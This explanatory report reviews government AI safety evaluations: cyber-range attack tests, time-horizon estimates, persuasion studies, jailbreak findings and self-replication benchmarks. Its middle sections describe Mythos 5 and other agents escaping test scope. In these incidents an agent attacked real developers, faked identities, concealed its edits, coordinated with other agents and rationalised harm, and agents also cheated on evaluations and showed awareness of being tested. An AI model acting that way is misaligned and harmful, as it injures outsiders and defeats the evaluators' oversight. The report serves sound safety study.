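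Later reports are better evidence that politics hasn't determined the results. The V4 report found that a Chinese model was cheaper than its American equivalent, and the GLM-5.2 report found that a Chinese model resisted every public hijacking attack. The centre published both findings even though they were awkward for an administration that wants the world to buy American AI.

The centre stopped publishing its results on censorship, which had been unfavourable to the Chinese models. In 2025 it measured how often a model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. TechRepublic reported that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The two sets of figures aren't comparable because the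 centre had expanded its questions in between. Both models repeated the party's narratives more often in Chinese than in English, so an English-only test would miss most of the problem.

None of the three reports from 2026 includes such a test, although the AI Action Plan called for one. The White House's reported order to stop publishing can't fully explain this, because the V4 report came out on 1 May, more than five weeks before news of the order. Khanna's letter asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The centre already has the questions in several languages, and it ran both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

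## UK tests of simulated network attacks

UK AISI uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. Kimi K3 broke through the network once in ten attempts. By July 2026 the best American models finished the attack more often than not, and OpenAI had published the institute's results in one of its own system cards.

### How The Last Ones works

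The short hacking tasks that the institutes gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 test one skill at a time. A real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step may still lose track of the overall attack. The UK institute therefore began using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that testers can attack without harming anyone. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a staff talk, discusses the limits of short tasks and why few existing ranges are suited to measuring AI risks.

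The Last Ones simulates an attack on a network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack takes 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it, so the test doesn't measure whether a model could get in from outside or would attack without being told to.

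An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI averages the number of steps the model completes, usually over ten attempts, and counts how many attempts reach the end. It calculated that, at advertised prices, one attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, so a set of ten cost about $850, a small sum for a government body.

The average number of steps completed can be misleading because the steps come in order, so a model that gets stuck at step 12 is never tested on step 20. The institute also warns that the record of steps doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Its second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack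 industrial systems.

The institute had outside help building the ranges. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the American security company SpecterOps, quotes the institute thanking the company for its "expertise in designing and building" them. The ranges are therefore weaker evidence of the institute's own engineering skill than Inspect is. They are still independent of the developers, which matters more for the test's credibility. But SpecterOps offers ready-made ranges to anyone evaluating AI models, so a developer could buy similar networks and practise on them.

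The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real network hard to attack. It has no defenders who respond to an intrusion and no defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The range also contains an intentional attack path, as UK AISI and CAISI noted in July, so a successful attack is always possible, which is not guaranteed on a real network.

### Results from April to July 2026

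Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished the attack. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The table covers the American models that have finished the attack and whose scores are published.

| Model | Date of result | The Last Ones completed | Other ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
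| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Cooling Tower not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | April–May 2026 | 2 of 10, or 3 of 10 | Doing Life: step 21 of 23 in 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Cooling Tower completed in 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | Doing Life: step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 |

The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Mythos Preview's advantage came largely from the three attacks it completed.

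Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as three versus six successes would appear more than a third of the time. The later version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed it before.

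The difference between the versions also affects how to interpret a pre-deployment test. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic gave the later version to its partners, so the April result was for a weaker model than the one outside organisations went on to use. The institute learned this by testing the product twice, and it concluded that a new version of an existing model can change its estimates as much as a new release.

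Sources disagree slightly on GPT-5.5's score. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and OpenAI's later card report two complete attacks out of ten, but the institute's own post in May reports three, possibly because the institute ran the test again. The difference affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded seven times. Seven looks like an improvement on two, since chance alone would produce so large a gap about 7% of the time, but an improvement on three is much less clear (about 18%).

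By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to the joint assessment of Kimi K3. A test that the strongest models usually pass cannot measure how much stronger the next ones are.

### OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the institute's results alongside those of six hacking tests that the company ran itself. One test used 63 public capture-the-flag challenges, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model had rarely solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, scored 96.7%. On the institute's expert-level tasks it scored 95%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The institute had confirmed, using different tasks, that the model could solve almost all challenges of this type.

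OpenAI's other five tests dealt with flaws in individual programs. In the most open-ended, called VulnLMP, the model spent days looking for new flaws in widely used, well-protected software. It found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model's cyber risk was "High", the second-highest level on its scale, rather than "Critical".

None of the six tests required the model to work its way through a company network. OpenAI included its own range test in the card for GPT-5.5, but in the card for GPT-5.6 it relied on outsiders for this kind of evidence. The institute's range results therefore added to OpenAI's own evidence, and OpenAI cited them in a separate section. It included the institute's judgement that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone gave it access and told it to. It also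 included the institute's warning that the test networks were much simpler and smaller than real ones.

At the front of the card, OpenAI wrote that its models had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The institute's third range, Doing Life, tests something close to this claim. It has 23 steps, with anti-virus software on every machine and older, weaker protocols switched off, though the institute considers it about as difficult overall as The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't complete it, which supports OpenAI's claim, but it reached step 21 in three of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for GPT-5.5. The last two steps may be much harder than the others, so the model was not necessarily close to succeeding. Even so, the result makes OpenAI's claim look less certain than it does in the summary. Readers know about the result only because OpenAI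 published it.

Irregular, a private security laboratory that also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found it level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. The new model succeeded 28% of the time on Irregular's long attack scenarios, about three points more than the old one. On its simulated network attacks, the new model scored 98% and the old one 100%. The institute's result, a rise from two successes to seven, suggests a bigger improvement. Both could be right, because a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing a long sequence. A model with a 96% chance of passing each of 32 steps would finish 27% of its attempts (0.96³²), and one with a 99% chance would finish 72%. The small number of attempts could also explain much of the disagreement.

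The public learned of the institute's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol mainly through OpenAI. As of late October, the institute's blog had a post on GPT-5.5's hacking ability but none devoted to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The July assessment of Kimi K3 provides a partial check because it reports a best score of seven out of ten, but it doesn't name the model that achieved it. In its hacking tests, the institute saw GPT-5.6 Sol try to cheat in 12% of samples, a figure OpenAI also published.

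The card for GPT-5.5 also had a section on the US centre's hacking tests, but the card for GPT-5.6 does not. Between the two releases, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. That order concerned the centre's own reports, so it may not explain why its results disappeared from OpenAI's cards.

### What the institute added on Mythos Preview

The institute tested Mythos Preview on its own cyber range, so its April result did not repeat an Anthropic test. Anthropic may already have learned the same thing from simulated networks of its own, but it credits the institute with finding vulnerabilities in the company's Mythos and Fable models.

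The comparison was almost certainly new to both companies. The institute reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack when OpenAI's best models did not, and a few weeks later that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to do so. A developer can test a rival's public model, but that model will refuse many hacking requests, so its score will be too low. For the July comparison, the two governments had the American companies' filters switched off.

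The institute has had to keep replacing its tests with harder ones, so its longest record covers skills that no longer distinguish the best models. Its easier tasks cover models going back to November 2022, but its published results on practitioner and expert tasks begin with models from August 2025, and the ranges are newer still. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, is therefore only partly right that the institute had an advantage because it had run the same hacking tests since 2023 and could compare like with like.

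### How fast the length of tasks is growing

The institute also tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can do with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes the calculation, which uses the institute's short, self-contained tasks and leaves out the ranges because the institute had only two at the time.

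1. The institute gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.
2. It runs each model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. It uses the success rates to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.
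4. It takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons.

The curve has the form *h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the months since then and *d* is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 the institute estimated *d* at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the first reasoning models in late 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year with the first estimate and 5.9 with the second.

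The revision may not be entirely due to faster progress. The institute stated the starting date only for the newer figure, and it based its earlier estimate on even fewer models. An estimate based on so few models can change a lot when a few more are added. But when the institute recalculated the newer figure leaving out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software tasks. METR uses different tasks and its own human timings, so this result supports the newer figure, though it covers a broader skill than hacking.

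Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either curve predicted. The suite's six longest tasks would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and it also solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the token limit.

Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or nearly five doublings, which would take 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview arrived a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. This rough comparison somewhat exaggerates the break because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so the curve was already above 16 minutes when it came out.

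The institute said it was unclear whether the two models represented an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests could not settle the question because, when a model solves the longest tasks every time, they cannot show how far beyond those tasks its horizon extends. Both models' estimates therefore have very large upper margins of error. The evidence is also weakest for the long tasks, since there are only six and each has few human timings.

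The token limit is the most debatable choice in the method. It keeps scores comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. But the limit is only a fortieth of what a model gets on The Last Ones, and the institute acknowledges that both the limit and its simple agent scaffold understate what recent models can do. In July UK AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore applies to one fixed token limit, and the rate would differ for an attacker who used more tokens.

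### Is the network too easy?

The institute's main claim from the range, made in April, was that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The range had no alarms, which affects how to use the success rates. An attacker with a 30% chance of success who can try five times will succeed at least once 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). On a monitored network, a failed first attempt may alert the defenders and make the second one harder, so the calculation would overstate the risk to a well-run company. It is a reasonable guide for an organisation that does not monitor its network.

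Two research papers criticise ranges of this kind. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) argues that a range without active defenders offers less and less resistance to AI agents, however complex it is. In its tests on professional and military-grade exercises with more than 20 machines and several sub-networks, an agent took full control in every scenario evaluated. Making The Last Ones larger would therefore probably not keep it difficult for long. The paper proposes adding AI defenders, which would improve along with the attackers.

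*RangeFactory* (2026) objects that existing tests rely on a few fixed scenarios designed by experts. It used AI agents to assemble 1,148 simulated networks automatically from environments that each contained one known flaw, and found a large gap between a model's ability to break into the first machine and its ability to keep going through the network. With so many networks, an odd feature of one hardly affects the overall result, whereas the institute had published results on only three ranges by July. But a network assembled automatically from separate flaws may resemble a real company's network less than one that experienced attackers designed.

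The institute had accepted much of this criticism before either paper could influence it. In April it wrote that environments without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It repeated the promise in May. Doing Life, which appeared in OpenAI's card in July, partly fulfils it, because anti-virus software on every machine is a real obstacle. But software that blocks known threats is much less of a challenge than a security team that notices intruders and shuts them out.

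AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers also tried models on a real system, asking them to look for security mistakes in the cloud platform that the institute uses for its own research. This avoids the objection that someone planted the weaknesses for the models to find. The exercise tested whether models could help defenders find faults, so it can't replace tests on a defended range as a measure of what an attacker could do.

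## UK tests of AI agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026, the UK institute's staff discovered that some models in its cyber range tests had also attacked real people and software unconnected to the exercise. The institute then built a simulation of similar behaviour and used it to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The July runs

Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, 43 of the 122 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

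In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent had chosen its targets because they happened to match details of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

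The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the other models' 44. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But one agent left messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so one episode may have affected several runs. The tests show that Mythos 5 can take unsanctioned actions, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would.

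The test's design also contributed. Mistakes in some task prompts led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the range, though in other runs it had everything it needed and still went outside. The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. What the agent believed is also unclear. iTnews quotes reasoning in which it judged that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real", though it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

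### The institute's own security

AISI had reasons to be more careful. In April it reported that an agent sealed in one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. Four days before the runs began, it also reported the cheating in its hacking evaluations. In mid-July Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, had disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems.

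AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. It wrote that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk for cyber ranges and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch these runs as they happened. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

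In August the institute promised to control network traffic more closely, use monitoring that could block an action in progress, and check that agents could solve each task in the intended way. Staff would have to justify giving a test internet access. They had also scanned about 40,000 old test records, according to iTnews. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* later reported that the institute had decided to run future evaluations without internet access.

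On 1 October AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. Some problems persisted in its hacking tests later that year. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a configuration mistake in the newest range gave OpenAI's latest models more access to the simulated company's internal systems than staff intended. The mistake could distort the results but was unlikely to hurt anyone outside, because the internet was off. The institute disclosed the mistake and said that the next version of the range would have stronger network isolation.

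Turning off the internet makes a test less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. A model's score in a sealed range may therefore understate what it could do for them. The institute wants to restrict access without losing this realism, which is harder than cutting the connection.

Companies may also become more cautious about giving outsiders unfiltered models. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Such rules are reasonable after these incidents, but they also give a developer more say over how outsiders test its models.

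### What the companies had already disclosed

By the time the institute published its report, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their agents had attacked real targets during tests. OpenAI had confirmed that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had escaped from one of its hacking evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

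The institute therefore confirmed that these companies' models could attack outsiders during a hacking test. Its staff found their own case two days before Anthropic's announcement, so they didn't need the company to tell them what to look for. They also noticed it faster than Anthropic noticed a fourth incident of its own, which dated from January but wasn't found until August because the company's first search had missed some records. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which had believed that its agents were offline and later searched about 481 million records.

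The UK runs added evidence that Mythos 5 deceived real people and that its agents cooperated with each other. In September Anthropic wrote that in its own four incidents Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal its actions. Mythos 5 did both in the UK runs. Anthropic's statement explicitly excluded the UK incident, so the two accounts don't conflict, but the company's incidents alone would have given too mild a picture of the model.

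Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier system cards, including a case in which Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. But the company admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of anything as severe as the 2026 incidents. The institute had not anticipated such behaviour either, and discovered it through a security alert rather than through the test's measurements. The July runs are therefore better evidence that the institute is willing to publish than that it can predict how a model will behave.

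### Why Mythos 5 kept going

The institute's follow-up work is stronger evidence of expertise. On 23 October it published experiments in which staff gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. According to The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, staff repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the model attacked just as often. It sometimes agreed that the attack would do harm and then carried it out.

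Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated, but never justified itself by making the opposite mistake. A merely confused agent should sometimes make both mistakes. The institute called this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that let it continue the task.

Anthropic had already published a similar conclusion on 9 September about its own incidents, which it attributed partly to "biased reasoning". The institute confirmed that conclusion with a different incident and its own experiments. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped when it received unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, while the institute's explicit corrections had no effect. Both results could be right, because a line in a summary may be less convincing to the model than direct evidence. The institute's result is more worrying because operators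 are more likely to rely on written instructions.

Anthropic published its own analysis of the UK incident on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The result supports the institute's finding that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to such attacks, although agents sharing accounts might partly explain the gap in the July runs.

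### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

The institute had a new test ready in time for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, just over five weeks after the July alarm. The model receives a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the internet and the results of everything the agent does, so it can't reach a real system. Testers check whether the agent attacks open-source software outside the challenge.

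The table compares the institute's results with those of other tests on the same two OpenAI models. Each figure is the share of runs in which the model misbehaved.

| Misbehaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside a hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a simulated message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
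| Falsifying data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacking outside software, no mention of the internet (3 September) | UK institute | Not given | 12% |
| Attacking outside software, limits stated more explicitly (3 September) | UK institute | Not given | 0.4% |
| Completing an attack on outside software (28 September) | UK institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol only in the institute's comparison. OpenAI wrote at the front of its card that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's launch announcement called Astra the company's most aligned model and cited the 0% result. The institute's findings contradicted the claim about scope for attacks on outside software. The institute also reported a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's published tests had not covered.

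OpenAI's 0% may still be correct. In its test, the forbidden target was part of the equipment around the hacking task, while in the institute's test it was software elsewhere on the internet. A model might learn not to attack test equipment without learning the same about strangers' software. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training but did not train Astra on this trap. It also acknowledges that the test involved only two planted services and gave limited evidence about other tasks.

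OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the institute's figures on 3 September, before the institute did. But it left them out of the safety overview at the front of the card, and the section that contains them has no results for earlier models. Readers could learn that Astra sometimes attacked outside software, but not that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published that comparison in its own post on 28 September, and also reported that the older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack.

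It is unclear why the institute's figure for Astra rose from 12% to 29.2%. The first figure comes from 60 of 499 runs, so its standard error is about 1.5 points, and the rise is too large to be due to chance. The institute may have changed the scenarios, the model's settings or the way it counted attacks.

The institute also reported results more favourable to Astra. A clearer statement of what was off limits cut the attack rate from 12% to 0.4% (2 of 500 runs), which suggests that careful instructions prevent most attacks. An operator who ran 1,000 agents on similar tasks without safeguards should still expect about four attacks. Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of the runs that staff had selected as more likely to produce attacks. The older models never asked, according to Help Net Security. However, Astra sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement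 as approval, even when it had recognised that the reply was probably automated.

A bigger doubt is whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, the danger is much smaller. The institute replied that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, as Mythos 5 did in July. Those cases make the worry reasonable, but they aren't evidence about Astra. Good results are also less reassuring when a model is aware of being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, Astra showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

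The institute said that information from earlier incidents had helped in designing tests, but that nobody yet knew how to spot entirely new kinds of failure in advance. OpenAI also based its planted-target test on an incident, the Hugging Face breach. Each organisation therefore tested Astra for a failure it had already seen in another model.

### Private evaluators

Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because its time was short and Astra often showed that it had detected that it was being tested. The security laboratory Irregular found another incident, which OpenAI disclosed on the same day as the UK report, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

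According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, METR investigated the Hugging Face breach and reconstructed how agents with an impossible task looked for a way out and came to work together on an unsanctioned message board. METR was examining an incident in OpenAI's tests, whereas the UK institute had run its agents itself and could replay the attack under changed conditions.

METR has since obtained unusually broad access to Anthropic. Under an initial eight-week agreement, METR can read records from outside the period of the company's four incidents, and Anthropic allows its employees to share confidential information with METR. They can extend the agreement only if both consent.

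The institute also planned to have METR, a non-profit that tests the same companies as the institute, review the institute's own mistakes in the July incident. In August the two were still working out the scope of the review.

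## UK studies of persuasion, self-replication and biology

Developers test their own models heavily for hacking, so much of the UK institute's work on hacking overlaps with theirs. Developers have published less about persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. Some critics objected, according to Fortune (2025). When OpenAI made the change, the institute had been running its own persuasion experiments for four months.

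### A study of 707 political issues

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults through an online survey service. The team came from the institute and universities including Oxford, the London School of Economics and MIT. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. Most then had a text conversation, averaging nine minutes, with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

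The average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the main training. Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added less than half a point. The best of eight prompts told the model to supply facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points but made the claims of the most persuasive models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with this prompt, compared with 78% with the others.

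The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would shift opinion most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A company's safeguards on its largest models therefore can't stop someone from building a persuasive chatbot.

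The work required no privileged access. The team used open-weight models and commercial services, including OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A well-funded university could have done the same, so the study is evidence of research skill and money more than of special government knowledge. But working without privileged access also meant that the developers had no control over the questions or the results.

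### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people, which the 2025 study had not done. The preprint, from the institute and Oxford, first appeared in June and reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments measured how participants' opinions changed on ten British policy questions.

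| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

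The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The experiment's rules also slowed the humans down by barring them from pasting text or typing while waiting for an answer. These rules kept out AI-generated replies, but a real campaign would give its staff prepared material. The results therefore probably overstate the AI's lead over a well-organised campaign, though the researchers are right that people who must compose each message themselves can't keep up.

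In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, Claude increased the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p, so the AI was just over three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, and at the top of that range the ratio would be about two. The 14.7p difference between the two effects is better established.

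Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. A single conversation is therefore most likely to matter when someone votes or donates soon afterwards. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a lasting effect.

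### Outside checks on the persuasion work

*Science* published the 2025 study in December 2025 after peer review. The 2026 study is still a preprint. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025), Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo called the 2025 work "very robust" but noted that its participants were all British, were paid and knew they were in an experiment. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome thought the real effects could be larger, because people outside a study use AI continually.

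Three Yale researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), ran a stricter test in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with two experiments on American policy questions involving 19,145 people. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, AI conversations raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. This confirms that current models can persuade, though a conversation also takes more of a person's time than a video of a minute or less.

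But the Yale team also reused the institute's fact-based prompt word for word and found no overall benefit. The prompt reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Loading a conversation with facts therefore doesn't suit every model. The institute's team used the same approach for all its models in the three opinion experiments of 2026, so some of OpenAI's models may be more persuasive than those results suggest.

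*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reported experiments in which 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions or donate. Conversations full of facts, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act. The Save the Children test therefore used a prompt about what each donation achieves instead.

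Outsiders can check only part of the 2026 work. The team published its data and code but only 24 conversations, because institute policy forbids sharing transcripts with third parties. Transcripts often contain personal details, and those labeled with their persuasive effect could be used to train a more persuasive model. Both are good reasons for the policy, but without the transcripts other researchers can't check the claim counts that the explanation of the AI's advantage depends on.

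There is little sign that these studies changed what developers do. Google DeepMind published its own framework for testing manipulation in human studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), eight months after the institute's first preprint, but the timing doesn't show that the preprint prompted it. No developer appears to have publicly credited the persuasion studies with a change to its models.

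### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of tests on models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute had more access to developers' models than their rivals normally get, so it could report that it had found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it tested.

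It also reported that an expert needed 10 minutes to find such an attack on one leading model and over seven hours on another released six months later. The institute attributes progress in this area to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's filters, and to companies' efforts to find and repair jailbreaks quickly. This is the clearest case of developers changing their practice in an area where the institute works. Its staff probably contributed, since they look for jailbreaks and tell the companies about them, but the report doesn't link any particular repair to their findings.

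### Self-replication

A self-replicating model would be hard to shut down because it would copy itself to other computers without human help. The institute tests for this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 simulated tasks such as passing a bank-style identity check or buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

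The institute wrote that a real attempt at self-replication was still unlikely to succeed. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and much less often if it were weak at the final stage. The tasks are also simpler than real self-replication, and nobody in them tries to stop the model.

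These results add to what developers had disclosed. In April 2025 OpenAI listed autonomous replication among the risks for which it was still developing tests and descriptions of how harm might occur. The institute had tested several companies' models on the same tasks.

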